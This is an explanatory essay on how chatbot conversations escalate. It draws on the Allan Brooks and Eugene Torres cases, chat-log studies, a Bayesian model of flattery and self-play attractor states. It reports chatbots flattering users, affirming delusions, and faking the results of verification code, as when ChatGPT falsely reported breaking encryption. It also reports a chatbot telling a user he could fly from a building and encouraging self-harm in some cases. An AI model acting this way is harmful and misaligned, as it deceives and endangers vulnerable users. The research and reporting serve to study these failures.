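A sudden ending could also hurt someone who is distressed. When a teacher stops a scene, the students are still in a room with other people. A person who has just told a chatbot that they want to die may be alone, and being told they have reached the turn limit could feel like rejection.

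Developers seem to take this seriously. According to AI News, Claude doesn't end a conversation if there are signs of self-harm, crisis or urgent danger. OpenAI's October post includes a model answer to a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer gently says that this isn't possible, offers ways to calm down, suggests talking to a doctor or a friend, and includes the line "Let's keep talking". These are design choices rather than measurements of harm, but they are easy to defend.

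The people whom ending a conversation could hurt most may also be the ones still typing after the safeguards have weakened. A hard cap on length would protect them from bad late replies, but would also leave them without a response. Letting the conversation continue avoids that, but relies on the model staying as careful after 300 messages as it was after three.

Handing the conversation to a person would avoid both problems. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring one-click messages or calls to a friend or relative, with suggested wording to make the first message less daunting. It was also considering a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT, though it expected this to take time.

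## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, 2025: a story that grew over three weeks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness and hadn't graduated from high school. He developed the formula with ChatGPT in conversations totaling 300 hours over 21 days, about 14 hours a day.

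Brooks later gave his chat history to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times. DT Next syndicated their analysis as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT over a million. He had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT had reassured him every time. The reporters read hundreds of the transcript's 3,000-odd pages and used AI systems to search it and summarise each day of the conversation. They checked the statistics with code, so the counts are more reliable than any impression of how steadily the story grew.

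### From pi to a force-field vest

On the afternoon of 6 May, Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video of a song about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. He already used the chatbot for recipes and advice about his divorce. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics, and he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

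Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, reviewed the transcript and sees this as a turning point. ChatGPT had been fairly straightforward and accurate until then, but afterwards it flattered Brooks. When he offered a vague idea about mathematics and time, it called the idea "revolutionary". This raised the emotion and the stakes, two of the three things that Holland says performers can strengthen, though the idea itself still had hardly any details.

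Over the next few days, the theory got a name, Chronoarithmics, and a central claim, that numbers can "emerge" over time instead of staying fixed. ChatGPT listed uses for it in logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics. On the fifth day, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich.

Brooks still wanted proof. ChatGPT told him it had run simulations and broken the kind of encryption that protects payments worldwide. This raised the stakes more than any other move, because a promising idea had become a danger to everyone and Brooks now had to warn people. ChatGPT drafted the warnings, and he sent them to security professionals and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for evidence.

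ChatGPT said the silence showed how serious the findings were. When Brooks wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, it wrote that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". The emotion had risen again, and Brooks was really frightened. He texted his best friend, Louis, telling him to forget everything he had said.

While Brooks waited for the authorities, ChatGPT suggested that "sound resonance" might let him talk to animals and build a levitation machine. It also generated a picture of a vest that could stop bullets, linked to laboratory equipment on Amazon, and wrote business plans with jobs for his friends. These moves mostly added details to the story.

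The conversation passes the three-part test more easily than Bing's did. From the first evening, a reader could write down "an untrained man's ideas about numbers matter more than he thought". The broken encryption is another instance of this, and the warnings and surveillance follow from it. The levitation machine fits more loosely, but ChatGPT presented it as an application of the same theory. Most of the claims are further from ordinary life than the ones before. Brooks and ChatGPT also built on each other's messages. Brooks supplied ideas, doubts and his emails to real officials, and ChatGPT used all of them.

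But the test compares each move with a base reality, which doesn't change on stage. The lawyer is still in a law office however many animals he asks for. Brooks seems to have added each claim he accepted to his idea of what was normal. Once he believed he had broken the world's encryption, it was reasonable to worry about surveillance. That worry was far removed from the question about pi, but Brooks got there in small steps.

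### Toner's "improv machines"

The first part of Toner's explanation is sycophancy, which she thinks developers can easily take too far. In April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so eager to please that users complained, and the company rolled it back within days.

The Times calls the second element a commitment to the part. The chatbot continues the story in its context, much as improvisers add to a scene. By the first midnight, Brooks and ChatGPT had established that they were inventing an earth-shattering kind of mathematics. Toner says it would have been "pretty lame" if ChatGPT had next told Brooks to take a break, get some sleep and talk to a friend. She thinks staying in character can override a company's safety guardrails, and that this becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, which OpenAI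 introduced that February, may make the problem worse.

Toner had already described chatbots as "improv machines" in an op-ed for TIME. She chose "machines" over "actors" partly because there is no person behind a chatbot's persona. In the op-ed, she advised people not to take a chatbot's answers at face value, just as they shouldn't rely on a fact they heard at an improv show.

An improviser might disagree that sending Brooks to bed would be a lame move, since Holland recommends resting the game and a British butler has every reason to fuss about his employer's meals and sleep. But the game would still be intact after the rest. When the Times tested other chatbots on a message in which Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they encouraged him to eat but also confirmed his breakthroughs.

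Sycophancy and commitment to the part are hard to tell apart in a transcript because both produce agreement. One piece of evidence is how the delusion ended. Near the end of May, when the experts still hadn't replied, Brooks described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that they were real at close to 0%. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange.

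The reporters then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original conversation and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpts came from. Gemini had rejected the story when Brooks summarised it in a first message, but went along with it when continuing the existing conversation. A model that simply flattered the user should have gone along with the story both times, so commitment to the role seems important.

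The comparison isn't controlled, though. Brooks may have phrased his question more sceptically than his earlier messages, and the version of Gemini he used at work may have differed from the one in the test. The reporters also used developer interfaces to reach the models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit based on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, compares those interfaces with ordinary chat windows because most people use the chat windows but researchers almost never test them.

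The test also complicates Toner's point about length. The reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages each time, which was enough to get agreement. A long conversation may be dangerous mainly because it gives a story time to become so extreme that even a short excerpt can lead a model to agree.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the Times that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course. Gibson had a similar difficulty in the church scene, where no step was much bigger than the one before. Askell said Anthropic was trying to get Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern when it detects grandiose thoughts or shifts in mood. Expressing concern could help even if the model never detects that the theory is absurd, because a person who has stopped eating needs help whether or not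 the mathematics is right.

Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who also read parts of the transcript, suspected that chatbots had learned the plot structure of thrillers and science fiction from their training text. He noticed how urgently ChatGPT told Brooks to act. He also wondered whether OpenAI's efforts to keep users engaged had produced the cliffhangers. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at OpenAI, replied that the company wants people to come back regularly but not to spend hours at a time. Moore's suspicion about engagement and Vallone's account could both be true, since a story with a new threat every day would bring most people back.

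### Reality checks that became part of the story

The main weakness of the comparison with improv is that Brooks didn't know he was in a scene. Performers agree with each other's intentions, in Besser's sense, and Brooks intended to find out whether something was true. For him the conversation wasn't role-play, although an OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right".

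Brooks's reality checks show the problem most clearly. At midnight on the first day, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT wrote that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks was asking about the conversation from outside it, but ChatGPT answered as if he were a character in a story about an unrecognised genius. It gave a believable reason why such a person might be right, which would be good exploring on stage.

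Hines says the voice of reason should help everyone notice what is weird and let it continue. Brooks's story continued even though he noticed something weird more than 50 times. If a performer stopped mid-scene and asked in an ordinary voice whether any of this was real, the partner would drop the character at once. Brooks could only type, so he couldn't change his voice to show that he was stepping out of the story. The only text reliably outside the story was the fine print under every conversation, which warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

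The proofs had the same flaw. ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack the encryption, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. It also falsely claimed that it could keep working while Brooks slept. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told the reporters that a language model asked for code to verify something will often cheat. He also noticed that the formulas mixed the precise mathematical meanings of words with their informal ones. A performer who mimes a phone call isn't lying, because everyone can see that there is no phone, but Brooks didn't have the expertise to tell a real simulation from a pretend one.

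Performers also have colleagues at the side of the stage who can end a scene. Brooks had Louis and other friends, but they were drawn in too. Louis called what was happening dramatic, like a TV series with a new development every day, and was a little jealous. By the time he recognised the obsession as unhealthy, he had a prospective job in one of the businesses.

Clinicians disagreed about how ill Brooks was. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use played a part. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither assessment is conclusive, because Vasan never met Brooks and the therapist met him only afterwards. Vasan also said that nobody is free from risk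 and that ChatGPT had made a small problem much worse.

### Eugene Torres and the man on the roof

Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, started using ChatGPT for office tasks in early 2025. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Torres, who had no history of mental illness, believed within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe, and that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Longreads (2025) quotes a message in which ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up.

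Torres asked ChatGPT whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall, but he survived.

As in Besser's roof scene, this question had a safe answer even for a chatbot that couldn't tell whether Torres was playing or serious. ChatGPT instead gave the literal "yes" that Besser warns against.

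Commitment to the part doesn't fully excuse ChatGPT's answer, because a committed improviser would also have objected. But the answer does follow from the story. If the world is a simulation and Torres is waking up from it, then perhaps its gravity needn't apply to him. Besser's "if, then" question leads to that conclusion, and it might make a good scene in a film. ChatGPT was good at asking what else is true, but an improviser who does that also keeps track of the other person in the scene, and ChatGPT failed to.

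### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Brooks and Torres became known because a newspaper wrote about them, so their conversations might not be typical even of people whom chatbots have harmed. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project, a support organisation that counted almost 300 similar cases, but a count doesn't show what people and chatbots wrote to each other.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, read the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They presented the study at FAccT 2026, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Some participants answered a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the conversations whose model the researchers could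 identify were with GPT-4o. OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-5, before the survey opened.

The researchers first read the logs and listed things to look for, which they called codes, and refined the list from 53 codes to 28. One code marks messages where the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient, and another marks messages where the user expresses romantic interest. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to score how well each code fitted each message on a scale of 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the most sensitive ones.

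To check the results, members of the team coded 560 examples themselves. The model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.61 on a similar measure.

On average across participants, the chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages. It ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%, and summarised what the user had just written in 36%. It endorsed a delusion in 29%, while users did so in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages.

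Some of these figures are probably too high. Half of the 560 examples were chosen at random. Among those, the model marked 49 matches, while the human majority agreed with 19 and found six it missed. The problem is worst for "grand significance", where humans agreed with four of the model's 13 matches and often disagreed with each other. The figures for sentience and romantic interest are much more reliable, with kappas of almost 0.9.

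Moore and colleagues often saw the chatbot rephrase a user's idea, extend it, and then call it unique and claim it had grand implications. This combines a "yes, and" with a rise in stakes in one message. The workshop handout also has performers repeat a partner's odd line, but there the repetition shows that someone found it odd.

The most serious messages were rare. The researchers checked each one by hand and found 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. They also found 82 messages expressing violent thoughts about others. The study's chart shows the chatbot encouraging these thoughts in a third of cases, though one passage in the text gives 17%. Either figure is alarming, but the data on both kinds of message come from very few people.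 Only three participants sent more than four of the suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four of the violent ones.

Moore and colleagues counted how many messages followed each message in a conversation, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Declarations of love may keep people typing, but people who are already attached to a chatbot probably both talk about love more and stay longer, and the analysis can't separate these explanations.

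The sample is a larger limitation. All 19 people had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how often chatbots lead to delusions. The chatbots affirmed the user in 65% of their messages, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether that figure is higher than in ordinary conversations, such as those about planning a holiday. One participant's conversations contain nearly a third of all the messages. The study also isn't fully independent of the press cases, because some participants had already appeared in the news, and the researchers thank Brooks for helping to connect them with others. The logs are good evidence of what such conversations contain, but researchers would have to apply the same codes to ordinary conversations to learn how much of that content is specific to conversations like these.

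### Who starts it, and who keeps it going

Moore and colleagues didn't count who introduced each claim, but their short summaries of the logs suggest the source varied. One user believed they had supernatural powers, and the chatbot agreed. Another came to believe they could see into the future because the chatbot had explained some physics incorrectly. A third asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot supplied a new theory called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

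*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who had been through such episodes. They said the episodes often started with practical tasks and moved into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Several began with fiction. One participant was writing a screenplay, became attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play it. So a conversation can begin as a scene that both sides treat as fiction, and they can stop treating it that way without anyone noticing.

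Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of the same number of people to study what happened after a claim appeared. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much such a message raised the chance of another. They separated four kinds of influence. For each, they estimated how strong the influence was at first and how many of the affected party's turns it took to fall by half. They then averaged the influence that had built up over the conversations:

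| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where an increase of 1.09 roughly triples the odds. A delusional message from a user has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fades almost immediately. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect it for longer. They also come more often, so each one arrives before the effect of the last has faded, and the effects add up. This is why the chatbot's average influence on itself is much higher than the user's average influence on themselves, although a single message has a similar effect in both cases.

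Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel. They point out that public discussion mostly blames sycophancy, which they classify as influence between the user and the chatbot, but that the chatbot's consistency with itself mattered more. This supports the second half of Toner's explanation. A developer who trains a model to keep a steady persona may therefore also be training it to sustain a delusion. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing whether chatbots can recover from a bad reply as well as avoid one.

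The method shows that delusional messages predict later ones, and that including the chatbot's influence on users improves the prediction, but none of this proves cause and effect. A third factor, such as the topic, could affect both the earlier and later messages. If a conversation is about telepathy, the next ten replies will probably be about telepathy too, and might count as delusional for that reason alone. The labelling could add to this, because the model that assigned the labels read the three previous messages as context and may have tended to give neighbouring messages the same label. An experiment would settle the matter, but it would involve deliberately drawing people into delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical.

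### A model of flattery and belief

Chandra and colleagues used simulated users to study whether flattery could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their model describes a user trying to decide whether a claim is true. In their example, the claim is that vaccines are safe, which is true in the model, and the user starts out 50% sure of it.

Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random according to her current belief, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
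2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a three-in-five chance of pointing towards the truth and a two-in-five chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering one says whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

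With these numbers, each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). One report that vaccines are dangerous takes the user from 50% to 60% sure that they are. She is now more likely to say so in the next round, and if she does, a flattering chatbot will support her again, with no plan to convince her of anything, and take her to 69%. Once she has received twelve more reports for the false side than for the true side, she is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

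They ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. With an impartial chatbot, almost no users spiralled. With one that flattered in every round, half did, because users tended to end up convinced of whichever opinion they voiced first. Even a chatbot that flattered in one round out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a flattering one, so false information alone doesn't explain the result.

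This user arguably isn't reasoning perfectly, since she is wrong about the chatbot, so Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows it may flatter her and works out how much from its replies. This second user spiralled much less often, but when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial one. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that she learned to discount it. Brooks and Torres both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on.

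Stopping the chatbot from making things up helps less than one might hope, because a truthful flatterer can still choose which fact to mention. Only 40% of all facts support the false belief, but when the chatbot has two to choose from, at least one supports it 64% of the time. A user who voices the false belief will therefore hear more true facts for it than against it. Truthful flattery was even more effective than invention against the informed user, probably because it is harder to detect.

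The model shows that flattery can be enough to produce false certainty, but it leaves out much of what happened to Brooks. His claims kept changing, from an insight to a broken code to a levitation machine, while the simulated user only becomes surer of one fixed claim, so the model doesn't include heightening. The simulated chatbot also isn't influenced by its own earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues found to be the strongest influence in real logs. And few people would start out 50% sure, as the simulated user does, that they had broken the world's encryption. Chandra and colleagues note that a user who starts closer to the truth spirals less often.

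The simulated user also has nobody else to ask, whereas Brooks could ask Gemini, and one answer from it ended a belief that had survived 50 reality checks inside the conversation. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a man called James who had a similar experience. He was still convinced that he needed to rescue his chatbot when he came across the Times article about Brooks, and he recognised his own story after a few paragraphs. He and Brooks now moderate a support group for people who have been through the same thing.

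## Chatbots talking to each other: escalation without a human partner

Roose asked Bing about its shadow self, and Brooks kept offering ChatGPT new ideas, so in both conversations the user helped escalate. Researchers can remove the user by connecting two chatbots and passing each one's replies to the other. They call this self-play when both are copies of the same model. Someone still has to write the opening prompt and choose how long the conversation lasts, but no human contributes in between.

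These conversations often become strange, and copies of one model tend to become strange in the same way each time. Researchers call the way of talking they settle into an attractor state, a term from mathematics. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor. Similarly, a model has an attractor state if its conversations end up alike even when they start on different topics.

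### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's testing. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them few instructions beyond lines such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely and wrote spiritual or poetic messages. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages standing for silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it didn't intentionally train the model to do this.

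In the card, Anthropic gives the 90–100% figure only for the opening discussion of consciousness and says "most" for the spiritual themes at the end. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) wrongly summarises the card as reporting that upwards of 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The spiral emoji appeared in only 33. It averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total. The words are therefore better evidence of a consistent pattern than the spirals.

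When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically had not reached the bliss, the emoji and the silence. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in the magazine Asterisk, Bowman says that models talking about any subject reach a natural stopping point, start being grateful for the discussion, and then converge on bliss. So the strangest part may begin when the conversation is over but neither copy can leave.

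The state also appeared in automated safety tests in which Anthropic gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached the state within 50 turns. One began with a detailed criminal plan and ended with lines about a gateless gate. The lower percentage suggests that a task, or a partner with other aims, makes the state less likely, but the two sets of conversations differed in too many ways to be sure which difference mattered.

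### Other models, other endings

Conversations between models other than Claude can also settle into a pattern. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, written during a research training programme called MATS, describes 30-turn conversations that began with five open-ended prompts. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. When the writer asked them to talk about climbing, they started with ordinary advice, moved on to how different gyms grade their routes, and ended by sending each other the same two lines, "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale".

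The writer then told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks or systems and to talk as a person would, but by turn 22 one copy was offering the other a branching set of choices for getting through a working day. The conversation stayed on climbing only when the writer combined this ban with a request to discuss climbing. It did so in all three runs, though it became extremely technical.

Giving one copy a human role didn't prevent escalation either. The writer had one copy of xAI's Grok play a user, who began by asking for help with a spreadsheet. Several turns later, both copies were writing mostly in capitals about fantasy football, beer and a boss fight in a video game.

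### Debates on 20 topics

The post relies on one person's reading of the transcripts. Ko and Geiping measured something similar with debates on 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and New Year's resolutions. They gave one model reasons to support a view and the other reasons to oppose it. The models debated for 20 turns, in self-play or in mixed pairs. Seven models took part in the mixed pairs. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in self-play, for ten turns, because of the cost.

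To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping used a program that turns each message into a list of 384 numbers, which serve as its coordinates. Messages with similar content and wording get nearby positions. The researchers subtracted the average position for each topic, so that two messages wouldn't count as similar just because both were about zoos. Then they looked at the position of each debate's last message.

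If a model has an attractor state, its final messages should land near each other and away from those of other models. Ko and Geiping's basin separation score compares these two distances:

S(A) = D(A, B) ÷ W(A)

W(A) is the spread of model A's final messages, measured as their average squared distance from their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final messages and those of model B, the other model for which this distance is smallest. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the distance to the nearest other model is greater than the spread of A's own messages. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's Gemini Flash.

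But a model can't score below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points, D(A, B), equals the spread of the first group, W(A), plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so dividing it by W(A) gives at least 1. Two models whose final messages were scattered in exactly the same way would score 2. So Nemotron's 1.50 doesn't show that it has a region of its own, and four of the eight models scored below 2. A low score doesn't prove that two regions overlap, because a model with very varied endings can score low even if its nearest neighbour is some distance away.

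Another of their measures, the silhouette score, is more informative. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The final messages scored 0.07 when grouped by model and −0.03 when grouped by topic. The grouping by model is weak, but stronger than chance would explain.

The marble comparison also needs qualification. If all of a model's debates converged on one point, the last messages on different topics should be more alike than the first. This was true of only three of the eight models: Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. For the other five, including both Claude models, the endings varied more than the beginnings. Ko and Geiping therefore describe broad "attractor-like" regions instead of single points.

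Three checks provide the best evidence that these regions belong to the models. Ko and Geiping ran self-play again without the opposing roles, calling both copies "discussants", and the models still moved apart into different regions. They also repeated some of the debates three times, and the repeats ended in similar places. Using a different program to turn messages into coordinates gave broadly the same results.

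### Which models gave way

In the mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's ending moved from its usual place in self-play towards its partner's. A pull of 0 means the ending moved no closer to the partner's usual place, and 1 means it reached it. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini and might have moved less with a different partner. Of the models with several partners, Nemotron moved most, at 0.59.

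Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash moved much further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards them. With Qwen, the difference was too small to tell which model moved further. Across all pairs, the two models' endings were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself, so partners usually influenced each other without becoming the same.

Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning phones in schools, it asked whether it and Gemini Flash Lite had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. This could have been a good voice-of-reason move, but Gemini simply agreed with the objection, praising the "critical metacognitive insight", and the two were soon discussing how their discussion worked.

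### Friendlier, but not more extreme

The distances measure where debates end up, not how intense they become. A debate could move a long way on the map by turning into a polite farewell. Ko and Geiping also had another language model rate each message for several traits, and comparing the ratings for the first three turns with those for the last three comes closer to measuring escalation. Agreement runs from −1 to 1, while force (how directly a speaker commits to a claim) and flattery run from 0 to 1.

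| Model | Agreement, early to late | Force, early to late | Flattery, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.12 to 0.53 | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.17 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.53 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.57 to 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 to 0.36 | 0.84 to 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.15 |
| Nemotron | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.28 |
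| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 to 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.54 |

All the models became more agreeable, although their instructions were to take opposite sides. Force hardly changed for most of them. Flattery rose for three models and fell for the other three, so a rise in flattery isn't a general result of models talking to each other.

Ko and Geiping also asked the models after each turn how strongly they agreed with statements about the topic. Without assigned roles, each model settled at its own level of support and didn't become steadily more extreme. In the mixed debates, Gemini, the GPT models and Qwen mostly moved towards the middle, while Grok kept a strong position throughout.

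These results come from debates about public policy, so a free conversation or a role-play might go differently. But they show that chatbots can talk to each other for 20 turns without ending in extremes.

### Continuing a pattern and amplifying it

A language model continues whatever patterns are already in its context. This is the simplest explanation for attractor states, and it may also account for Bing's repeated declarations of love. In self-play, the same model writes both sides, so neither is likely to introduce a different pattern. Mehta and colleagues found a related effect in chats with people, where a chatbot's own delusional messages made it more likely to produce further ones.

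The climbing conversation ended in exact repetition. Ko and Geiping found that consecutive messages shared more and more of their wording over the course of a debate. On a measure of overlap where identical messages score 1, the GPT models, Gemini and Nemotron rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 and then levelled off. Claude and Grok rose only to about 0.2, so they must have settled into something other than repeated wording. Ko and Geiping also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions.

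But models' tendency to continue patterns doesn't explain which pattern a conversation settles into. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports the results of running the same prompts on versions of OLMo, an open model, saved at different stages of its training. At one stage, every conversation locked into two messages that repeated word for word. After a later stage, the conversations varied much more and included programming lessons and a fantasy story that kept progressing. Towards the end of another stage, four conversations out of five had turned into brief messages about waiting and being present. All these versions continued patterns, so their training must have influenced which ones they settled into.

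The other explanation is mutual amplification, in which each copy of the model has a slight tendency in some direction and returns a slightly stronger version of what it received. Scott Alexander proposed this for Claude in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on Astral Codex Ten. He compares it to asking an image generator to copy a picture, then copy the copy, hundreds of times. In his examples, a bias too small to notice in one copy built up until the people had turned into racial caricatures and everything else in the picture had disappeared.

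Alexander suggests that in training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, Anthropic made it "kind of a hippie". This wouldn't show if someone asked about flatworm genetics, but two such characters with nothing else to discuss would keep encouraging each other. He calls this "just a theory". Bowman thinks it "feels about right", while Fish is surprised that the same tendency dominates almost every time, since he would expect a model to have many.

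Amplification has less direct evidence than pattern continuation. The image example shows that small biases can build up, but it has no second speaker. Ko and Geiping found that some models led their partners to flatter more than those partners did in self-play. Amplification would require this kind of influence, but the finding doesn't show that each reply was stronger than the message before it.

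The later stages of the bliss conversations are harder to explain this way. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that if each copy exaggerated the other, the conversation should become more and more manic. According to Bowman and Fish, it becomes manic but then calms down, until there may be many empty turns followed by a single candle emoji. Fish describes several phase changes, whereas simple reinforcement would predict one steady path. The topic might also contribute, since researchers have linked conversations about a model's own nature to movement along the Assistant Axis, a direction in its internal activity related to its default persona.

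Researchers could test amplification directly by giving a model messages that range from mildly grateful to ecstatic and rating the intensity of its replies. If every reply were more intense than the message it answered, the conversation should keep escalating. If the model answered mild messages more intensely but ecstatic ones less intensely, the conversation should settle somewhere in between.

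### An illustration with two curves

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between growing and settling. Suppose a conversation starts with an intensity of 1. In the growing version, intensity rises by 10% every turn. In the settling version, the conversation has a resting level of 5, and each turn closes 20% of the remaining gap, so the first turn adds 0.8 (20% of 4) and the next adds 0.64.

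| Turn | Growing by 10% a turn | Closing 20% of the gap to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 4.57 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 4.95 |
| 40 | 45.26 | 5.00 |

After 20 turns, the first conversation is about 6.7 times as intense as at the start and is rising faster than at any earlier point. The second has reached about 4.95 times and has almost stopped rising. But the second is ahead until turn 17, so someone who read only the first ten turns would probably worry about the second conversation rather than the first.

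Most of the findings look more like the second curve. Word overlap rose and then levelled off, stances settled, and repeated debates ended in similar regions. The trait ratings are weaker evidence, because a rating with a maximum of 1 has to stop rising at some point, and comparing early turns with late ones doesn't show what happened in between. The bliss conversations fit neither curve well, since they rise, peak and then become quiet.

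### How settling differs from a game

A game has no level at which it settles, so performers can keep heightening it until someone ends the scene. Two chatbots talking to each other can instead settle into a stable pattern and continue for another hundred turns without escalating further.

In Sawyer's account of the dramatic frame, a different opening line can lead to a completely different scene, but in the Claude conversations different openings led to much the same place. Bowman wrote openings meant to produce the apocalyptic prophecies he had seen in similar experiments online, but he got almost none and saw the bliss instead.

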